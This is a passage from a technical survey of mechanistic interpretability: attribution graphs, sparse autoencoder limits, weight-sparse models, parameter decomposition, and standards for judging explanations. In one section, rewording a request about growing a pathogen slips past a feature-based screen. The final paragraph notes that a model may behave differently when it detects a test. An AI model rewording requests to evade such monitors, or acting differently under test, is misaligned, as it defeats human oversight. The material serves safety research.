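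To explain a particular output, researchers correct the replacement model by adding the difference between the original model's values and its predictions. If an MLP layer outputs $(2, 1)$ and the transcoder predicts $(1.8, 0.4)$, adding the error $(0.2, 0.6)$ makes the output exact. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, the corrected model behaves identically to the original only on that prompt, because another prompt would need different corrections.

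Ameisen and colleagues also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on the prompt, so the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. A feature $s$ with strength $a_s$ contributes $a_s w_{s \to t}$ to a later feature $t$, where $w_{s \to t}$ combines all the direct routes between them. These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the errors. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so it shows how much the missing part of the computation affected the result, but not what that part was or what caused it.

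Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using 30 million features. When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which promoted "Austin". It also showed a direct path from Dallas to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", so the model was using the intermediate step.

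### How much influence passes through features

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score, which is stricter, is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens through features alone.

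On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A version with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. Path length explains most of the difference. If a share $c$ of the input at each step comes from known sources, a path of $n$ steps avoids errors with a probability of roughly $c^n$. The average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones, and

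$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60, \qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40.$$

An error of about a fifth at each step can therefore hide more than half of a longer computation.

People read graphs that cover less than this, because a full graph can have millions of edges and has to be cut down. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph cut down to 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, while the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. People's labels for the nodes are also approximate. In a study of addition, where they could check every case, Ameisen and colleagues found that a feature they had thought represented sums ending in 5 was actually for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9.

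The scores also don't measure how well the graph explains why the model attends to one word and not another. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It omits the important step, which is that the model attended to "Sally" because that word had followed "Aunt". The graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War also doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

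A high score also doesn't prove that the features do what the original MLPs do. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the corrected replacement model and made the same changes in the original. The effects were similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Larger dictionaries gave higher completeness and replacement scores, but there were signs that they reproduced the effects of these changes slightly less well.

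Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a subjective estimate for prompts they chose themselves, so it isn't a success rate for ordinary use. They add that even in the successful cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one failure that matters for safety, Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Claude refused it. They couldn't trace what had set off the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

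Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for tracing circuits in models with public weights, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended attribution graphs to a Gemma model that also processes images. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and a Llama model with a billion weights. These scores are higher than those for Anthropic's example prompt, but they are weak evidence that the method has improved, because the models and prompts are different. The definitions of the scores also vary. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the website Neuronpedia counts only features that someone has put into a labelled group.

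Researchers have made less progress in explaining attention. Gao and colleagues describe a method by Kamath and colleagues (2025) that traces attention to pairs of features, one on the token that attends and one on the token it attends to. The method explains some attention patterns but seldom yields a simple circuit, because the computation is spread over many heads.

### Whether larger dictionaries close the gap

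If dictionaries are simply too small, researchers could fix the problem with more computing power. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) measured how the reconstruction error for GPT-4 depends on the number of entries $n$ and the number active at a time $k$. The best fit was

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second doesn't depend on its size. With 32 active entries and a dictionary of 16 million, the formula gives about 0.10 for the first term and 0.20 for the second, so two-thirds of the error would remain however large the dictionary became. Expanding it to a billion entries would only lower the total from 0.30 to 0.25. Allowing 128 active entries instead of 32 lowers the second term only to 0.18.

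GPT-4's larger successors may be even harder to explain, since bigger models needed bigger dictionaries to reach the same error, and for them the error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew.

The constant term is less certain than the formula suggests. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) notes that the original fit had no constant term, that one was added only when wider dictionaries showed the error levelling off, and that the measurements covered a single layer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that the constant is extrapolated beyond the sizes anyone has trained. The constant describes one family of autoencoders and doesn't prove that every method must leave the same error. Still, the results are a good reason to doubt that larger SAEs of the same design will be enough.

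### Training a model with fewer connections

Another option is to train a network that is easier to explain. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they then looked for the smallest circuit that performed well while every other part of the model was held at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

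The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

A circuit for counting brackets provides better evidence, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict a mistake that nobody had yet looked for. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text, so a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

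These explanations are unusually thorough, but they cover little of each model. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each. Even the four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 32 of which the circuit doesn't use.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) attempts broader coverage by explaining single weights. It finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights have an understandable role, far more than in ordinary models. It also treats the zero weights as trivially interpretable. If 99.9 per cent of a model's weights were zero, that would give 99.9 per cent coverage without explaining any of the others, so the share of non-zero weights explained is the more useful figure.

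Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have struggled to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits simple, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

To try to explain ordinary models, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In one task, they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second task. They suggest building bridges only for important subjects such as deception, which would take fewer resources than covering everything a model does.

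### Decomposing the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues leave the model as it is and divide up its weights instead of its activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

Each subcomponent reads the activation along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

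A second network learns to estimate how important each subcomponent is for each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. During training, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply the subcomponent by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, and require the model's output to stay almost the same. If $g_c = 0$, they can remove the subcomponent completely, partly or not at all, in any combination with others. If two subcomponents cancel each other out, both count as important, because removing only one changes the output even though removing both does not. The training procedure searches for the combinations of $m_c$ values that damage the output most.

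*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) applied an earlier version of parameter decomposition to toy models. The 2026 version decomposes a language model with four layers and 67 million weights into about 10,000 subcomponents. On average, 205 of them matter for any one token. The decomposition leaves out the embedding matrix, which contains more than half of the model's weights.

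The results depend heavily on the choice of measure. In this table, loss recovered uses a comparison loss of 10.83, the loss the model would have if it gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary equal probability.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Loss recovered | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82% |
| All, with unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 98.4% | 27% |
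| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 97.2% | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8% |

The bottom two rows are the fairest test of the explanation because they keep only the parts it identifies as important for each token. In those rows, the explanation recovers 8 to 12 per cent of the training compute. The SAE for GPT-4 recovers about the same share, but it covers only one layer of a large model, while the explanation covers every layer of a much smaller one. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute equally efficiently.

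The decomposition also fails under a sustained attack. A 20-step search for harmful combinations made the model's predictions diverge from the original's by 0.83, where 0 means identical. After 160 steps, the divergence was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think an explanation should have to withstand every such attack, but a divergence this large means that parts marked as unimportant can have a large combined effect.

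Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied a similar approach to models as large as Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights. They link every subcomponent to a feature in the activations and train it to reproduce the output of its own matrix, so they don't have to run the rest of the model. To test the subcomponents of one matrix from Gemma-2-2B, they showed a language model five texts, four of which activated a given subcomponent. It picked out the fifth 62 per cent of the time. For the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, it did no better than chance, which is 20 per cent. But Cao and colleagues evaluated only one matrix in each model. The largest model with a decomposition of nearly all its layers' weights is still the one with 67 million weights.

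### What the unexplained part might be

Researchers often call the unexplained part "dark matter". It could be noise that the model doesn't use, a poor fit to features already in the dictionary, a large number of rare features, or structure that a list of directions can't capture well. Each possibility predicts a different experimental result:

| Possible explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
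|---|---|---|
| Noise | Replace the unexplained part with one from an unrelated text | The model predicts equally well |
| Poor fit | Keep the dictionary but search for the best code for each activation | The error falls sharply |
| Rare features | Enlarge the dictionary and allow more active entries | The error keeps falling, and most new entries respond to few texts |
| Another kind of structure | Fit a different kind of description with equally many adjustable numbers | The error is lower on new texts, and changes to the model have the predicted effects |

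Noise can't be the whole answer. Inserting an SAE removes the unexplained part, and GPT-4's predictions became much worse when that happened.

Some of the unexplained computation is probably due to poorly fitted dictionaries. For example, the standard sparsity penalty makes features activate slightly too weakly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also mentions entries that never activate, which leave a dictionary with fewer usable features than its size suggests.

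There is also direct evidence for rare or missing features. Leask and colleagues kept finding new information in larger dictionaries, and Ameisen and colleagues attribute some of their errors to dictionaries too small to hold every concept. But if missing features were the only cause, the error shouldn't level off as dictionaries grow. The model may use more features at once than the SAE allows, which would reconcile the two findings. The formula for GPT-4 gives this idea little support, since quadrupling the number of active entries lowers the constant term by only about 11 per cent. However, the formula holds only when that number is small.

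*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) provides some evidence for another kind of structure. It divides the unexplained variance into features that a larger SAE would find, a part that a linear function can predict, and a nonlinear remainder. SAEs trained on earlier parts of the network reduced the nonlinear remainder, so some of it must be information that the usual method misses. Lubana and colleagues' finding that activations contain a large, slowly changing part also fits this explanation. Curved arrangements of features could also contribute, but they wouldn't by themselves make the error level off, because a large enough dictionary can approximate a curve to any accuracy.

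## What a sufficient explanation would have to show

No explanation yet covers everything a language model does, so researchers have to decide when a partial one is good enough. That depends on what the explanation claims and how people want to use it. Several groups have proposed standards for deciding this, and most include a test that an explanation can fail.

### A stated behaviour and range of inputs

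Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, treat an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about a network. Before looking for one, researchers have to settle which questions it should answer and how much each one counts, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. If $N(q)$ is the network's answer to a question $q$, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that follows from explanation $e$, the average error is

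$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(N(q), S_e(q))\big],$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two answers are.

Suppose 90 per cent of the questions are about which verb a model will output, and 10 per cent are about how that output changes when an experimenter disables an attention head. An explanation that always gets the first kind right and the second kind wrong has an average error of 10 per cent. If both kinds counted equally, its error would be 50 per cent. Researchers can choose the questions, so no single explanation is correct for every purpose. But once they have chosen, the network determines which explanations have the lowest error.

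The range of inputs over which an explanation holds matters just as much. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness only relative to a particular distribution of inputs. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how narrow that range can be. They looked for small wording changes that would alter which 20 features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or transcoder were most active. They compared the top-20 lists before and after each change, measuring overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. Replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap for GPT-2's SAE to 0.27 in the worst layer, so only eight or nine of the 20 features stayed in the list. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, about two did. Across the other models and tools, changing one word left a worst-layer overlap of 0.37 to 0.70.

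In one example, rewording a request about growing a pathogen changed its features from the biological sense of "culture" to the workplace sense. Someone screening requests by their features would have let the reworded version through. The SAE may still have represented the model accurately, because the model itself may have processed "culture" in the workplace sense. Single-word changes altered the model's next-word prediction 21 per cent of the time. Either way, a researcher who has tested only one wording shouldn't claim that an explanation covers every paraphrase.

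### A causal claim no stronger than its evidence

Joshi and colleagues match claims to evidence using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its three levels are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at the next.

If a probe can predict from a model's activations at one layer whether it will refuse a request, that is evidence of an association. Researchers can read the information at that layer, but the model might not use it there. Changing the activations and measuring the refusal rate is an intervention, which supports a claim about average effects on the prompts tested. A counterfactual claim concerns one case, such as what change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it granted.

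Very different individual effects can produce the same average. Suppose an intervention raises the number of refusals from 40 to 60 out of 100 prompts. It might have turned 20 answers into refusals and changed nothing else, or it might have reversed the model's response to all 100 prompts. With a neural network, researchers can find out by rerunning each prompt with the intervention. A claim such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the danger" is much harder to check, because researchers first have to know which activations amount to recognising the danger.

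Joshi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to common methods. For example, a description that predicts when a feature is active gives no information about what the feature causes.

### What each part does and how the parts fit together

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on the history of neuroscience to argue that showing a part matters is only an early step. They propose five principles:

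- Treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis.
- Check that the network uses the information it represents.
- Find out what each part does, as well as whether it matters.
- Find out how the parts depend on one another.
- Look for what stays the same across conditions and across copies of the network, and revise the choice of unit if necessary.

They add that researchers should ask at every step how much a result depends on the way they measured it.

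Experiments on zebra finches show why a part's importance doesn't reveal its role. Briefly silencing one region of a finch's brain immediately disrupts its song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs other regions that receive signals from the silenced one. Someone who saw only the first experiment would therefore overestimate how much singing depends on the region.

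Researchers can test a component's proposed role by predicting what an intervention on it should change and what it should leave the same. If Gao and colleagues' account of the quotation-mark circuit is right, changing only the neuron that records the type of mark should make the model close the string with the wrong type of mark but in the same place. If the model stopped closing strings at all, that would be evidence against the account.

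Finding out how parts depend on one another requires disabling them in combination. When researchers briefly silenced the motor-planning area in one half of a mouse's brain, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced it in both halves, activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Each half could apparently restore the other's activity. In the simpler case of the XOR network, either pair of hidden neurons can compute XOR by itself, so someone who removed only one pair would conclude that it does nothing.

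### Chance findings and uncertainty

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for chance results. With 10,000 independent tests and a 5 per cent threshold, about 500 would appear significant by chance.

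Interpretability methods can produce false findings. Méloux and colleagues gave random weights to BERT, an older language model, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple probe could still predict better than chance whether a review was positive. They recommend running the same analysis on randomised copies of a network and checking whether the trained network gives a clearly stronger result. If the trained network were no different from the randomised copies, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all 19 of them. They consider this test a very low bar, since an explanation can beat random networks and still be wrong.

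A more demanding comparison uses random circuits from the trained network itself. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) sets out statistical tests of this kind and lets researchers choose how good a circuit has to be. Suppose the aim is to show that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than at least 90 per cent of random circuits. If that were false, the chance of it beating 29 random circuits in a row would be at most

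$$0.9^{29} \approx 0.047.$$

Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to report a range of plausible explanations instead of a single best one. Reporting a range is routine for a simple effect. If an intervention stops a model from refusing 30 of 100 randomly chosen prompts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 21 to 39 per cent, and more prompts would narrow it.

More data may not settle where a mechanism is. If two proposed circuits predict the same results in every experiment, someone who starts out thinking them equally likely should still think so after a million trials. An honest report would include both circuits. It should also allow for variation between methods, since Mahale found that analysts' choices alone could change the conclusion about a circuit in GPT-2.

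### Equivalent explanations

Having two explanations is harmless if they are equivalent. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. An explanation could then be unique up to equivalence, meaning that all explanations that fit are equivalent.

Nobody can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva use an approximate test that compares two models without first interpreting either. They make variants of each model by altering components outside the circuit for a task, which shouldn't change how the model solves that task. They check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variants or the other model. Their similarity measure allows for linear changes of coordinates, so rotating the residual stream doesn't affect the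 result.

If the two models work in the same way, a model's own variant should be the closer match only about half the time. If they work differently, it should be closer nearly every time. When the variant is closer in a share $p$ of the comparisons, the score is

$$1 - |2p - 1|,$$

which is 1 when $p = 0.5$, 0.5 when $p = 0.75$, and 0 when $p = 1$.

Sun and Toneva first tried the test on models whose underlying programs they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two count to find duplicates. They turned each program into 100 different transformers. Models built from the same program scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the test also detected that some programs were more alike than others.

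They then tested language models on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and only 0.13 between them. If a small model is equivalent to a large one on some task, researchers could study the small one instead. The results suggest that the Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion weights are equivalent on this task. However, the smaller model also scored unexpectedly high against a GPT-2 model, and nobody knows why.

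The test requires researchers to know which components are outside the circuit. If they have the wrong circuit, their variants may solve the task differently from the original. The test also shows only whether two models share an interpretation, not what it is. To compare two rival accounts of one network, researchers would have to build networks that implement each one, as Sun and Toneva did with their six programs.

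Whether two explanations seem equivalent also depends on the available experiments. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. Looking at them and weighing them reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Researchers who claim that two explanations are equivalent should therefore say which interventions they tried.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

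An explanation can pass all these tests and still leave out something that matters on untested inputs. Compact proofs address this by turning an explanation into a guarantee about performance. Gross and colleagues write a program that calculates a number $b$ from a network's weights, and prove that $b$ never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights. They measure the length of the whole proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs, and its tightness by how close $b$ is to the true accuracy. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof of the same guarantee, or a tighter guarantee at the same length.

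For the networks that find the largest number in a sequence, the proof that uses separate paths checks only simplified sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network is right on every simplified version of a sequence, it is also right on the sequence itself. This leaves at most about a million cases, compared with 16.8 million in the brute-force proof. The proof also assumes the worst order of the numbers, which weakens its guarantee only slightly because the network almost ignores order.

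Gross and colleagues shorten the proof further by using the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. In the combined query and key matrix, the direction for size is about 600 times stronger than the next strongest. The proof treats this direction exactly and assumes the worst case for the rest.

How much this assumption weakens the proven bound depends on how well researchers understand the parts. Suppose the network's margin in favour of the right answer is $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$, and a short proof can examine only two variables at a time. Let $f$ be 0 when $y = 0$ and 10 when $y = 1$. Let $g$ average 10 when $y = 0$ and 0 when $y = 1$, and vary by up to 1 either way with $z$. The margin is never below 9. But adding the lowest value of $f$ to the lowest value of $g$ gives $0 - 1 = -1$, because it combines the value of $f$ at $y = 0$ with a value of $g$ at $y = 1$. Someone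 who knows that $g$ depends mainly on $y$ can first add its average for each $y$ to $f$. That sum is always 10, and the remaining variation with $z$ lowers it by at most 1, so the proof gives the correct minimum of 9.

The table shows what this averaging step and other knowledge contribute. The unexplained dimensions are roughly the number of values someone who accepts the proof's assumptions would still have to measure to know how the network behaves. Brute force leaves $2^{30}$ of them, one score for each of 64 answers to each of $2^{24}$ sequences.

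| What the proof uses | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the mechanism | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ | 99.92% |
| Separate paths | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ | 95.3% |
| Separate paths and the pattern of attention | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging step | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ | 34.9% |

Comparisons between the 151 networks also support the link between good explanations and tight guarantees. When Gross and colleagues used proofs that treat attention as depending on size alone, networks that fitted this description more closely tended to get tighter guarantees.

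The main obstacle to a tight guarantee is that small errors can add up. If 100 unexplained parts each shift the output by 0.01 in random directions, the total shift is typically about 0.1. But unless a proof rules out the shifts all pointing the same way, it must allow for a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix in the attention calculation separately, the error bound they proved was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made it useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors cancel. If so, a correct explanation could fail this standard. So although a tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, failing to get one is only weak evidence that the explanation is wrong.

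### Other networks and larger models

An explanation also has to state which versions of a model it covers, since further training can change features and circuits. Compact proofs are convenient for this because researchers can rerun the same program on new weights. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies compact proofs to networks that combine elements of a mathematical group, as in addition on a clock face. The proofs supported the paper's explanation for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks where the proofs failed turned out not to fit the explanation, so the failures helped show where it stops applying.

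For language models, compact proofs are still far from practical. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to avoid writing a new proof by hand for each model and task. It uses a crosscoder that describes every layer of one model with a shared code. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error after layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \leq K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify an earlier error and $t_l$ is the new error it adds. If every layer could double the earlier error and add 0.1, the limit would be 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and about 102 after ten.

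This method gave no useful guarantee for the whole of a 33-million-weight language model that writes simple stories, though it did give one within a single MLP layer. Part of the error arises because several features affect the same neuron. Penalising this during training raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30 to 60 per cent, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. In the middle layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63 per cent of the full reconstruction's performance for a crosscoder trained this way, compared with 10 per cent for a standard one. This should make proofs easier, but it doesn't yet produce one for the whole model.

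Another approach is to prove less about a larger model. Ladner and Althoff take a small region around a model's activations and prove a limit $\delta$ on the SAE's error throughout it:

$$|x_i - \hat{x}_i| \leq \delta \quad \text{for every activation } x \text{ in the region and every coordinate } i.$$

For layer 1 of GPT-2, the proven limit was typically below 1. It was much looser in later layers. Searches for bad cases also found larger errors there, so a weak proof method wasn't the only cause. Retraining the layer 6 SAE with this test in mind reduced the limit by about 90 per cent. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to stay on the list throughout the region. The proofs also treat each layer separately, because current verification software can't follow a region of inputs through the whole model.

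Hadad and colleagues offer a similar guarantee for circuits in small image networks. They can prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's for every combination of values that the rest of the network could take for inputs in a chosen region. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing the rest of the network at zero or at average values, and the result can depend on which they choose.

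### Guarantees at a chosen scale

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) hope to stop errors from accumulating by using renormalisation, a set of methods from physics for describing a system in less detail while accounting for the effects of what is left out. For example, a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without knowing the position of every molecule. For a network, researchers would choose a quantity to predict, an acceptable error and a level of detail. The method would return a smaller set of features, ranked by importance, and a limit on how much everything left out could affect the predicted quantity.

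If $c$ stands for the features they keep and $u$ for the detail they discard, the guarantee for a quantity $X$ would have the form

$$|X(c,u) - X(c,u')| \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{for all allowed } u \text{ and } u'.$$

For example, if $X = 3c + 0.01u$ and $u$ lies between −1 and 1, discarding $u$ can change $X$ by at most 0.02. But detail that varies only slightly isn't always safe to discard. If $X = 3c + 100u$ and $u$ lies between −0.01 and 0.01, discarding $u$ can change $X$ by as much as 2.

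A compact proof has to assume the worst case for anything it leaves unexplained. Greenspan and colleagues hope to find a structure in networks that makes fine details matter less at coarser scales, which would justify a less pessimistic assumption. Only some physical systems have this structure, and it is unclear whether language models do. Their proposal is a research agenda and doesn't yet provide a guarantee for any trained network. They expect the first results to come from toy models.

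They also distinguish a strict guarantee from a probabilistic one, which they consider more achievable. The difference matters for safety because, even if the discarded detail has little effect in 99.99 per cent of cases, a model could still behave dangerously in the remaining 0.01 per cent.

### What different purposes require

Few uses of an explanation require it to meet every standard. The table suggests what four common purposes need.

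| Requirement | Scientific insight | Editing a behaviour | Audit | Showing that a dangerous mechanism is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated behaviour and inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, including unusual inputs |
| Causal evidence | For the proposed mechanism | For the edit and its side effects | For every causal claim | For every route to the behaviour |
| Roles and organisation of parts | Yes | Only if the edit relies on them | Only if the audit makes claims about them | Only if the proof relies on them |
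| Null models and uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for any part that relies on sampling |
| Uniqueness up to equivalence | Yes | No | For the audit's conclusions | No, if the bound holds |
| Bound on what is left out | Useful | On side effects, if mistakes are costly | On the behaviour under audit | Yes |
| Stated model versions | Ideally several models | The edited model | The model in use | The model in use, after every update |

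A scientist who wants to know how networks do arithmetic needs an account of what the parts do and some reason to prefer it to rival accounts. The account can leave out most of the model. It is more valuable if it applies to several networks, even if different components do the arithmetic in each.

For someone editing a model's behaviour, the effect of the edit matters more than the explanation for it. A steering vector that reliably stops a model from inventing facts is useful even if there are several possible explanations of how it works. The editor still has to test other behaviours, because the vector may affect them too.

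An auditor needs conclusions that another competent analyst would also reach. Mahale proposes one way to test this, which is to require that a large majority of reasonable analyses support a claim. Two analysts can find different circuits as long as they agree on the audit's conclusion, for example that a lending model doesn't use an applicant's nationality.

Showing that a dangerous mechanism is absent requires the strongest guarantee, but not always an explanation. The brute-force proof for the largest-number networks checks every possible input, so it doesn't require understanding how the networks work. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this, so a proof would have to be much shorter, and the compact proofs suggest that shorter proofs require more understanding of the model.

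Testing a model on a sample of prompts can't make up for an incomplete explanation. If a model behaves well on 300 randomly chosen prompts, we can be 95 per cent confident only that it misbehaves on less than about 1 per cent of such prompts. At a rate of 1 per cent, a model that answers ten million prompts a day would misbehave 100,000 times a day. This limit also assumes that the test prompts are like those in actual use and that the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test.
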